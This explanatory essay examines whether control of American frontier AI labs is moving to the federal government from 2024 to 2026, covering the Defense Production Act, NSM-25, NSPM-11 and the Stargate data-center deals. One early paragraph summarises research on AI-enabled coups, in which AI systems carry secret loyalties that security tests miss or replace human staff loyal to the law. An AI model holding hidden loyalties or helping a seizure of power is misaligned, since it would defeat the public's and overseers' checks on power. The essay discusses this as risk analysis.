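# Is Control of American AI Moving to the Government? The Evidence from 2024 to 2026

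## What it would mean for the state to control AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Private companies build the American ones, and the best known of these AI labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Between 2024 and December 2026, the federal government became a customer of the labs, tested their models and helped them get land and electricity. In a few episodes in 2026, it was also an adversary that could take a product off the market. The government is more active in AI than before, but that doesn't necessarily give it more control, since a government can spend heavily on a technology and still decide very little about it.

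### Three outcomes and four questions

Under state command, the government decides what the labs build, who may use it and for what, and the labs cannot refuse. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The US Army ran it from 1942, decided on its one product, owned the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and spent about $2 billion that few members of Congress knew about. Private firms still did much of the work, so state command does not require government employees to do everything. DuPont built and ran the Hanford reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Its managers made many engineering decisions but had no say in what the plutonium was for.

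Under lab autonomy, the labs keep those decisions, and the government is an ordinary regulator and one customer among many. Commercial software developed this way. Microsoft chose what went into Windows and sold it to federal agencies much as it sold it to banks. The government's main role was as a regulator, most famously when the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against the company in 1998. Software companies still needed the government's permission for some things. For much of the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption as a munition, so Netscape gave foreign users a browser with weaker encryption than the American edition.

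Under fusion, the government and the labs depend on each other and make decisions jointly, but the labs stay privately owned. Lockheed during the Cold War is a fair model. The Air Force and the CIA set requirements and paid for development, while Lockheed had the engineers and its stockholders still owned the company. Lockheed could decline to bid on a particular aircraft, but it and the Pentagon could hardly have done without each other. When Lockheed neared bankruptcy in 1971, Congress approved $250 million in loan guarantees.

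The term "nationalization" is too broad to be much use alone, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* also argues. Hard nationalization means that the government takes ownership or direct operational control of a lab. Soft nationalization means that it gains substantial control through contracts, permissions, security rules or part-ownership, without taking the lab over. Soft nationalization is a process that can stop at fusion or continue to state command.

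Four questions help to place any given episode. The test is this reference's own.

| | State command | Lab autonomy | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is built? | The government | The lab | Both, by negotiation |
| Who decides who may use it and for what? | The government | The lab, within general law | Both; either can hold up a use |
| Who can refuse? | Only the government | Either side, at the price of some lost business | Either side, at a price that hurts both |
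| Who owns it and pays? | Usually the government | Private investors and customers | Private owners, with public money or help |

Of the four, a lab's ability to refuse matters most. A lab that turns down a government request may lose one contract, every federal customer, or permission to release its model, or its executives may face prosecution. At some point the penalties become so severe that the lab cannot refuse in practice, and the terms of a deal seldom show where that point is. Ownership is the easiest to check, but it can mislead, because a government may hold shares without a vote or own nothing and still dictate terms. It also matters which part of the government is acting. A president's order that a court suspends the next week is weaker evidence of state command than an order that stands.

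Who controls AI matters because rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that sufficiently capable systems would weaken this protection. Military and government leaders could replace human staff with AI loyal only to them, and the heads of AI projects could build in secret loyalties that security tests miss. A shorter version, Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, adds the danger that a few people get exclusive access to the strongest capabilities, and it names project leaders, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. At present, labs and the government can check each other. A lab can refuse to build such a system for a president, and a government can investigate a lab's executives. State command removes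 the lab's check. Fusion may remove both, because a government that relies on a lab has reason not to investigate it closely, and a lab that relies on official favor has reason not to refuse requests. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), labeled a rough research note, considers whether the West should pool its most advanced AI work in one project. If there are several projects, people outside any one of them understand the technology and have models of similar strength, but a government refused by one lab can also go to another. These dangers depend on AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials, and courts, legislatures and rival firms would not disappear as soon as a lab and a ministry became close.

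### The levers

Purchasing is the mildest form of control, because a lab can refuse a contract if it doesn't accept the government's conditions. The pressure on the lab depends on how much of its income comes from the government and on whether other customers follow the government's lead, as banks and defense contractors may if an agency declares a supplier unsafe.

The government's power to grant or refuse permission works differently, because a lab cannot get around it by finding another customer. The government licenses exports, clears staff to see secrets, reviews foreign investment and approves construction. Each power has its own purpose, but an official who can delay a license can use the delay to bargain over something else, and a lab whose models earn money by the day will quickly lose revenue.

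Large data centers also need land and electricity in quantities that few private sites offer. The government owns land, and it can pay for power lines and fuel supply. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes an example from October 2026. The Energy Department offered up to $50 million for a project to add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia, relying on a presidential finding that grid infrastructure is essential to national defense. Another $42 million went to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The announcements stressed energy security and consumers' bills, and several of the projects had the backing of Republicans in close election races. This pattern indicates that officials have considerable discretion over whom they help. The government could use the same discretion to attach conditions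 when it brings power to a data center.

How much control ownership gives the state depends on the terms. Ordinary shares bring a claim on profits and perhaps some votes, and a special share can carry a veto over a sale or a change of strategy. Proposals for public stakes in the labs became a subject of open political debate in 2026. A stake with neither votes nor a veto would change the answer to only one of the four questions.

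Compulsion is left, and for AI the discussion nearly always comes round to a single statute.

### What the Defense Production Act can and cannot do

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to put government orders first and direct industry for national defense. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, the original Act contained seven authorities, but Congress let four lapse in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to cap prices and wages. The current Act therefore gives the president no power to confiscate an AI lab. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills because Congress had not authorized it, so hard nationalization against an owner's will would very probably need a new law.

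Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three surviving parts of the Act. Title I contains the powers of compulsion. Title III offers loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to firms that expand supplies the military needs, and the energy money above came from it. Title VII contains general provisions, two of which look like ready-made tools for fusion: voluntary agreements between government and industry, and a reserve of executives whom the government can call into public service.

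Title VII of the Act also contains the power to gather information, which President Joe Biden used on the labs. His 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on their training runs, the results of attempts to break their models' safeguards, and the protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The administration began enforcing the requirement to report safety tests in January 2024 (Boak, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, 2024). The order gave officials information about the models but no power to block them. President Donald Trump later rescinded it.

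Title I gives the government far stronger powers. The clearest account of how it might apply to a lab is law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), which divides it into two powers. The first lets the government require a company to fill government orders before all others, which for a lab would mean giving the government priority access to the service that all its customers use. Agencies routinely use this power for software as well as hardware, and its legal basis is firm.

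The other power lets the president require a company to accept a contract and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary. The government used it during the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers, and two administrations used it during the coronavirus pandemic to direct medical supplies. Otherwise it has rarely been used. Rozenshtein relies for this on James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who found that allocation had hardly been used since Korea.

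How far this could reach into an AI lab probably depends on whether the government is asking for a product the company already sells. If the government wanted an existing model without the lab's usage policy, the contract terms that forbid certain uses, its lawyers would argue that the weights are the same and only the conditions of sale differ. The lab would answer that its limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks both sides have a serious case, but that the broad allocation language arguably favors the government.

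An order to retrain the model to remove its built-in restraints would be harder to defend, because the result looks like a new product. A federal regulation lets companies reject priority orders for items they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine also makes judges wary of reading vast powers into vague wording, and forced retraining might amount to compelled speech under the First Amendment, though that question is unsettled. The government's one textual argument in reply would be that the Act defines services to include the development of critical technology. The Act gives the government its strongest authority over who gets an existing model first. An order to train an entirely new model to the Pentagon's design would be even harder to defend than forced retraining, so the Act alone would be a weak legal basis for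 an AI Manhattan Project.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Title I also requires the president to find that the material is scarce and critical to national defense, and that the need cannot otherwise be met without severely disrupting the civilian market. Computing capacity might meet these conditions, but a model's weights fit them poorly because anyone who has the weights can copy them for almost nothing.

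The power is still useful as a threat. Disobedience carries criminal penalties, so a lab would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for an emergency order, which can arrive within days. In February 2026, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, Rozenshtein wrote that the uncertainty might itself be the point, because the threat only had to be credible enough to change the company's behavior.

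The Act also expires unless Congress renews it, and it lapsed briefly in the autumn of 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the August text of a stopgap bill, moved the deadline from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The president signed the stopgap on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and the Energy Department was still using the Act in October. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a longer renewal that would confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Because the president declares national emergencies, this restriction is looser than it sounds.

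### The starting point in mid-2024

Judged by the four questions, the labs were close to autonomous in mid-2024. They chose what to train and when to release it. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and venture investors supplied the capital. Government contracts with the labs were small, and agencies that wanted a frontier model often got it through a cloud provider. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned all military applications, and the Pentagon had no obvious way to object.

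AI safety depended mostly on voluntary promises by companies. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and protect the weights. Sixteen companies made broader pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A company that broke its promises risked embarrassment and perhaps a less friendly Congress. The main exception was the federal reporting requirement under the Defense Production Act, which labs were legally obliged to follow.

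### What forecasters expected

Several people thought this arrangement could not last. The most widely read was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, in June 2024. He called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work, strikingly plausible by 2027. According to the chapter summary carried by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he expected the national security state to take notice as the race intensified, and "some form of government AGI project" to exist by 2027 or 2028. He thought no startup could handle superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) also highlighted his claims that superintelligence would become the country's most important defense project and that lax security would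 leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

The technical half of this forecast has held up better than the political half. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard that runs to May 2026, the blogger Dubach found most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure fulfilled, supported or on track. The political program had mostly stalled or reversed. The labs had not merged voluntarily, Congress had not approved trillions in spending, export controls had loosened, and nobody had invoked the Defense Production Act for a national project. Dubach rightly treats that verdict as provisional, because the forecast's window doesn't open until January 2027. The forecast's phrase "some form of" is also loose. A large classified program at a private lab might satisfy it even if the government took no decisions away from the lab, and people now betting on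 nationalization need much tighter definitions.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that this was the top item among 32 recommendations. Because it was only advice, its publication is weaker evidence of a move toward state control than its adoption would have been. The plan also differed from the original Manhattan Project. The commission wanted Congress to authorize multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, which is how Washington bought bombers from Lockheed and is closer to fusion than to anything General Groves ran at Hanford. By the following February, Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) found broad bipartisan support for outcompeting China but little intention, in Congress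 or the new administration, to regulate the industry much. A government with those priorities is more likely to offer the labs money and power than to give them orders.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, had made a more cautious forecast in August 2024. *Soft Nationalization* predicted that the government would gain control of the labs gradually, through many separate policy levers, and recommended that researchers plan for a wide range of scenarios. That caution makes the forecast hard to refute, since almost any new contract or security rule could count in its favor. In a reply to a reader, one of its authors was more specific, arguing that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. If so, the answers to the four questions should diverge over time, with the government pressing hard on security and military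 use but leaving the labs to decide most of what they build.

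## The October 2024 national security memorandum

On October 24, 2024, twelve days before the presidential election, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, or NSM-25. It can be read as the first stage of the gradual soft nationalization that Convergence Analysis had predicted two months earlier. A national security memorandum is a presidential order that federal agencies must follow, but it is not a statute and cannot by itself oblige a private company to do anything. President Trump rescinded and replaced NSM-25 on June 5, 2026.

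### Executive Order 14110 and its reporting rule

NSM-25 began as one item in Executive Order 14110, which Biden issued on October 30, 2023, and which covered AI broadly. One section of the order (text on GovInfo, the government's online archive) gave White House staff 270 days to draft a memorandum on AI in military and intelligence work. Another contained the reporting duty under the Defense Production Act. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). That was several times the outside estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

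The Commerce Department conducted a compulsory survey of the labs on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would require companies to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that dropped below the thresholds would still have to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

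Commerce's legal argument for the requirement was mostly about military supply, although safety tests were its best-known part. The Defense Production Act lets the government study whether American industry can support national defense. Officials argued that weapons makers would need frontier models, so the government had to know who was building them and be ready to ensure that they "are available to the defense industrial base." This argument comes close to treating the labs as defense suppliers. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November, and Commerce did not finish it before Biden left office.

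### The August 2024 testing agreements

On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a small testing body inside the Commerce Department, announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would let the institute examine major new models before and after release. The institute would share its findings and suggest safety improvements, but it could not block a release.

The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on October 22, two days before Biden signed NSM-25. They tested OpenAI's o1 before its full release in December.

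### Orders to agencies and requests to labs

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25, 2024) turned this arrangement into policy. It made the Safety Institute the labs' main point of contact with the government. Within 180 days, the institute had to pursue testing of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation." OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to cooperate, so the target added little. The testers were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, carry out harmful acts on its own, or automate the development of other models with these capabilities. If they found a serious danger, the institute would tell the developer and recommend a remedy, which the developer was not required to adopt.

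The memorandum assigned tests that needed classified information to other agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, had 120 days to develop classified tests of how much a model could speed up cyberattacks. The Energy Department, which looks after the nuclear arsenal, had the same time to work toward tests for nuclear and radiological risks. The department's first evaluation of a frontier model was due within 180 days. Its staff would test models unmodified and, where appropriate, after extra training meant to bring out dangerous abilities. Biden also told the department to prepare the technical and legal means to move companies' private models into its facilities quickly. All of this testing was also voluntary for the labs.

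The memorandum required the Energy Department to recommend, in a yearly assessment, any corrective action needed to stop models from disclosing nuclear secrets protected by an older and much stronger law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design even when a private person works it out without government help, and disclosing it can be a crime. A lab whose model could explain bomb design might therefore have had little choice about fixing it. But courts have hardly tested how far the Act reaches information of private origin, so its power to compel such a fix is possible but not established.

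Biden also treated foreign spying on the labs as a national security problem, but he set no security standards for them. White House staff and intelligence officials had 90 days to recommend changes to intelligence priorities that would help agencies spot threats to AI companies and chipmakers. The Director of National Intelligence had 180 days to list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt the AI supply chain. The committee that reviews foreign investment, which could already hold up deals, was now to consider whether a deal would expose training methods or model weights.

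Much of the rest concerned buying and using AI. Pentagon and intelligence officials had 30 days to form a working group on procurement, and 210 days to recommend changes to the purchasing rules so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete. Labs could choose whether to bid. Agencies also had to speed up hiring, approve AI systems faster and share them with one another. The government was in a hurry because the recent advances had come mostly from outside it, and the private sector held much of the computing power and expertise.

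### Limits on the government's own use

Biden paired faster adoption of AI with restrictions on how agencies could use it. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), the companion to NSM-25, prohibited nine kinds of use. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They also had to keep a human involved in any action critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

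Several of the prohibitions were weaker than they sounded. An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if it had rigorously tested the system and assigned trained staff to oversee the estimates. The ban on suppressing free speech covered only suppression that was already illegal.

Agencies could put AI to "high-impact" uses only after weighing the benefits against the risks, testing the system in realistic conditions and training its operators. These uses included identifying people in real time from biometrics, labeling someone a suspected terrorist, and deploying malicious software that could spread without human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the precautions for up to a year, and could renew the waiver, but could not waive the nine prohibitions. Autonomous weapons stayed under a separate Pentagon directive.

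The framework required intelligence agencies using a lab's model to observe some limits even if the sales contract contained none. However, the lab had no say in those limits, and the government could remove them without asking the lab.

### What happened after January 2025

Biden left office 88 days after signing NSM-25. Only a few organizational tasks were due by then, such as forming working groups and appointing chief AI officers. The 90-day tasks were due two days after Trump's inauguration, and the NSA's cyber tests a month after that. Most of the work was therefore left to the new administration, which could decide whether to do it.

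Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). NSM-25 was not among the 78 actions he revoked, but he gave his national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. Three days later, he signed a second order directing officials to review policies that stemmed from Executive Order 14110 and, if necessary, suspend or revise them, as AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarizes. NSM-25 was subject to both reviews, since it was a Biden memorandum issued to carry out Executive Order 14110.

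LawAI, a legal research group, had pointed out after the election that Trump could rescind NSM-25 on his first day, but that national security policy tends to change less between administrations than other policy. NSM-25 stayed formally in force for another sixteen months. It is hard to establish how much of it agencies carried out in that time, because their progress reports went to the president and some of the work was classified.

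The Commerce Department still has the power to collect reports from the labs, although the end of Executive Order 14110 removed the instruction to do so. The power comes from the Defense Production Act, and the older order that delegated it to the department was not among the 78 revoked. A president could send the labs another compulsory survey without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

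The testing agreements also survived, since they were between the institute and the two companies and did not depend on either document. Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. That September, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of continued testing with it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and "associated guidance," which includes the framework. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, an analysis by a Washington law firm, also treats NSM-25 as rescinded. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates." Much of NSM-25's substance continued,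 however.

| Subject | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Faster purchasing, hiring and approval | Kept, with a push to bring in the newest models from several vendors |
| Foreign spying | Better intelligence on threats and closer scrutiny of foreign investment | Help with security and staff vetting for willing companies |
| Civilian testing before release | Voluntary, through the Safety Institute | Left out |
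| Classified testing | Cyber tests by the NSA, nuclear tests by the Energy Department | Standard test methods for national security AI, with no specific order for nuclear tests |
| Agencies' own use | Nine prohibitions, and precautions for high-impact uses | General duties to obey the law and avoid censorship and unlawful surveillance |
| Vendors' control of systems in use | No provision | No company may be able to disable or materially change a system without federal approval |

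The biggest loss was the framework. The public text of NSPM-11 has nothing as specific as the nine prohibitions and does not mention nuclear weapons. The privacy advocacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Trump gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to write a new policy on the use of AI in national security systems and issue a classified annex.

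Agencies also need waivers for a different purpose. Under Biden they needed one to skip a safety precaution, whereas under Trump they need one to keep a contract with a company that has repeatedly acted against the policies in NSPM-11. Breaking Defense noted that such a waiver could let the NSA keep using Claude Mythos, a model made by Anthropic, the company the termination rule most obviously targets.

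*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, assesses the Trump memorandum that replaced Biden's. In it, Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, found more continuity than change in the policies that affect national security agencies. His view is fair for adoption and for the principle that commanders answer for how they use AI, but it is less convincing for testing. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, observed that Biden had relied on voluntary testing of frontier models by a civilian standards body, whereas Trump brought testing inside the national security agencies and made assurance a term of the contract.

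### How far NSM-25 drew the labs in

NSM-25 was arguably the first step in drawing the labs into the national security state. GZERO Media (2024) described it as Biden's case for "military-industrial cooperation on AI." The memorandum gave the labs a permanent contact in government and added their trade secrets to what American intelligence tries to protect. It also directed the NSA and the Energy Department to learn how to test frontier models. Any later system requiring permission to release a model would need those skills, because a government that can't evaluate a model has no sensible basis for delaying its release.

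Such a system began to form in June 2026, when Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework through which labs could give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, according to the text filed with the Federal Register. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some tasks in his order resemble those in Executive Order 14110.

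The resemblance does not show that one led to the other. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes an administration that first gave the companies a fair amount of freedom and later took a more "custodial" stance. Models had become much better at cyberattacks in the meantime, which might have pushed any president toward more control. NSM-25 may have made the change easier by getting agencies and labs used to working together, but there is little evidence for that.

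The opposite reading better describes who held power in 2024, because NSM-25 left decisions about building and releasing models with the labs. A lab could refuse every test, train what it liked and release a model over the institute's objections without penalty under NSM-25. Laws on nuclear secrets and foreign investment did constrain the labs, but they were narrow and much older. The reporting duty was compulsory, but it came from the earlier order and only required labs to provide information.

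The classified tests came closest to fusion because the government needed the labs' models and the labs needed classified knowledge about weapons to assess the models' dangers. In 2024 either side could have walked away without losing much. By 2026, Nguyen wrote, the national security agencies ran on AI infrastructure that they did not own and could not easily give up. Trump responded in NSPM-11 by increasing the penalty for labs that refuse. A company that repeatedly insists on its own limits can now lose its contracts across the national security agencies, including subcontracts.

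## Stargate and federal help with land, power and computing

On January 21, 2025, President Trump's first full day back in office, the heads of OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the software company Oracle joined him at the White House to announce Stargate. Stargate is a private venture to build data centers for OpenAI, though the setting made it look like a federal project. Its stated goal of $500 billion was more than ten times what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. Federal help for Stargate and similar projects has mostly taken the form of land, permits and electricity.

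### Who pays for Stargate and who owns it

According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a new company intended to invest $500 billion over four years and to start deploying $100 billion of it immediately. SoftBank Group's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists the first shareholders as SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, according to AIwire's *Stargate Project Launches with $500B AI Investment Led by SoftBank and OpenAI* (2025). The only government linked to the founding investors was a foreign one, Abu Dhabi's, which backs the MGX fund. Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity, but he offered no federal investment. The government later showed that it was willing to own part of a technology company when it took a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

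Stargate soon became a label for separate deals. Usually one company owns the building, another buys the chips, and OpenAI pays to use them. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe built the buildings and Oracle runs the computers. Oracle also owns the chips at a much larger site, described in *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's database of data centers. Most of the money therefore comes from other companies' shareholders and lenders, who rely on OpenAI's promise to pay them back over many years.

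Parts of Abilene began running in September 2025. The New Mexico site was still under construction a year later, and Epoch AI's capacity figure for it is a projection for the end of 2028. Financing has moved faster than construction. Oracle said on November 20, 2026 that it had fully funded its contract with OpenAI through stock and bond sales and supplier credit, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). The $500 billion is harder to check because the spending is spread across many companies' accounts.

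### From Biden's siting order to Trump's permitting order

President Biden had started the federal program a week before the Stargate announcement. Executive Order 14141, signed on January 14, 2025, told the Defense and Energy Departments to each find at least three sites on federal land and lease them to companies that would build AI data centers. The companies would have to pay all the costs, bring enough new clean power to match their consumption, meet labor and security standards, and take part in evaluations of what the models developed there meant for national security. The last condition matters most for control because it would have tied the use of federal land to the testing of a lab's models, although a lab could still have avoided it by building on private land.

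Trump left Biden's order in force for six months, and in April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 possible sites. On July 23 he signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which rescinded Biden's order, as REGlobal's *Federal action to fuel data center boom* notes. This also removed the conditions about security and model evaluations. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), complained of "pages of DEI and climate requirements."

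The new order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with power lines, chip factories and other supporting projects. It directs agencies to simplify environmental reviews and offer financial support. Columbia Law School's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers* lists the possible forms: loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, in which the government promises to buy some of what a project produces. A president cannot appropriate money, so agencies can offer this support only with funds and powers that Congress has already given them. The AI Action Plan, published the same day, has a similar chapter on infrastructure.

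### The Energy Department's sites

The day after Trump signed the order, the Department of Energy picked four of its 16 sites and invited private developers to build there. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) reported that the department asked for proposals for three of them that September. It did the same for the fourth, Paducah, in November. Development moved fastest at a fifth site, Portsmouth in southern Ohio, which was outside this competition.

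| Site | Developer | Planned size | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, a SoftBank company, with OpenAI as tenant | About 8 gigawatts of computing equipment | First land leased; first 800 megawatts due in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra Energy supplying power | 1.8 gigawatts | Developers chosen in July; completion due in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Lease under negotiation from July |
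| Idaho National Laboratory and Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Competitive selection | Set by proposals | Call for proposals issued in September 2025 |

A gigawatt can supply roughly 750,000 homes, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River all supported the American nuclear program during the Cold War, so they have large plots, water and power lines. They also need expensive cleanup. The Energy Department expects the Paducah cleanup to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion.

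The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the investment in Paducah at more than $100 billion, all privately funded, and says that Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the electricity contract. Savannah River is less advanced. NNSA (2026), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, selected the contractor Amentum for negotiations but stressed that this was not a final award.

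Portsmouth is the site that matters most to a lab. The Department of Energy announced the project on March 20, 2026, in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). The public terms mostly concern what SB Energy must pay for. According to a Department of Energy fact sheet (2026), an SB Energy affiliate leases federal land, and the company pays for faster cleanup and for $4.2 billion of transmission lines. It must also pay for power plants and lines even if it doesn't use the power, and in emergencies it must cut its consumption or send backup power to the grid. These promises follow Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is meant to keep the cost of data centers off household electricity bills.

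The lease is phased and covered about 189 acres by April 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Environmental Site Assessment (ESA) of Batch 1 Leased Property* (2026), which states the land's purpose but not the rent. SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center* describes a much larger part of the campus, a complex on about 2,700 acres of private land beside the federal site. If the two figures describe separate plots, the federal land leased so far is about 7 percent of the total (189 ÷ 2,889).

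OpenAI is one step removed from the government because it rents from SB Energy, which will build, own and operate the data center under a 20-year lease, as OpenAI (2026) announced in August. OpenAI starts paying only when finished capacity becomes available, and it plans to use the site both to train frontier models and to serve customers. The published terms do not give federal officials a say in either activity. The Energy Department suggested, as an aspiration, that the data center "could have dedicated support" for research on fusion, quantum computing and national security.

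SB Energy might also fail to deliver. When it filed to go public, it had solar farms and batteries in operation but no data centers. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026) compares the company's revenue of $138.7 million in the first half of 2026 with its $430 billion backlog of data center contracts. SB Energy warned in the filing that the projects might not finish on time "or at all."

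### The quarrel over a federal backstop

By early November 2025, OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and it expected to end the year with revenue running at about $20 billion a year. On November 5, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps the government to help finance its chips. She spoke of a federal "backstop," a guarantee that taxpayers would repay lenders if OpenAI defaulted, which would make the loans cheaper.

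Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five companies building frontier models, and that if one failed the others would take its place. He still wanted to make permitting and power generation easier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies from bad decisions.

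Both sides remained open to some public money. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. In October, the company had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chipmakers to AI data centers. The government also kept lending to electricity companies. Later that November, the Energy Department lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had agreed to buy the reactor's power for 20 years. Thomas (2026), in *US nuclear restarts*, warns that such loans could put public money at risk. Through loans like Constellation's, federal credit can support a technology company's data centers even when the borrower is a utility.

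If OpenAI had obtained a guarantee, the government would probably have gained some control over the company. Lockheed's guarantees came with a federal oversight board, because a guarantor wants to know how the borrower spends the money. OpenAI avoided that kind of supervision by giving up the idea, which also spared the government the risk of having to cover the company's debts.

The chipmaker Nvidia, a private company, took on much of the risk instead. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) reported that Nvidia might back the borrowing for an OpenAI site. The following month, Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, described the reported terms for Portsmouth. If OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the property at a loss, Nvidia will cover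 up to $105 billion of the shortfall. The guarantee covers 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia may extend it to another 3.78. If it declines, OpenAI must find a different guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's computing equipment, so a supplier is limiting a lab's choice of chips.

### Government ownership of power plants

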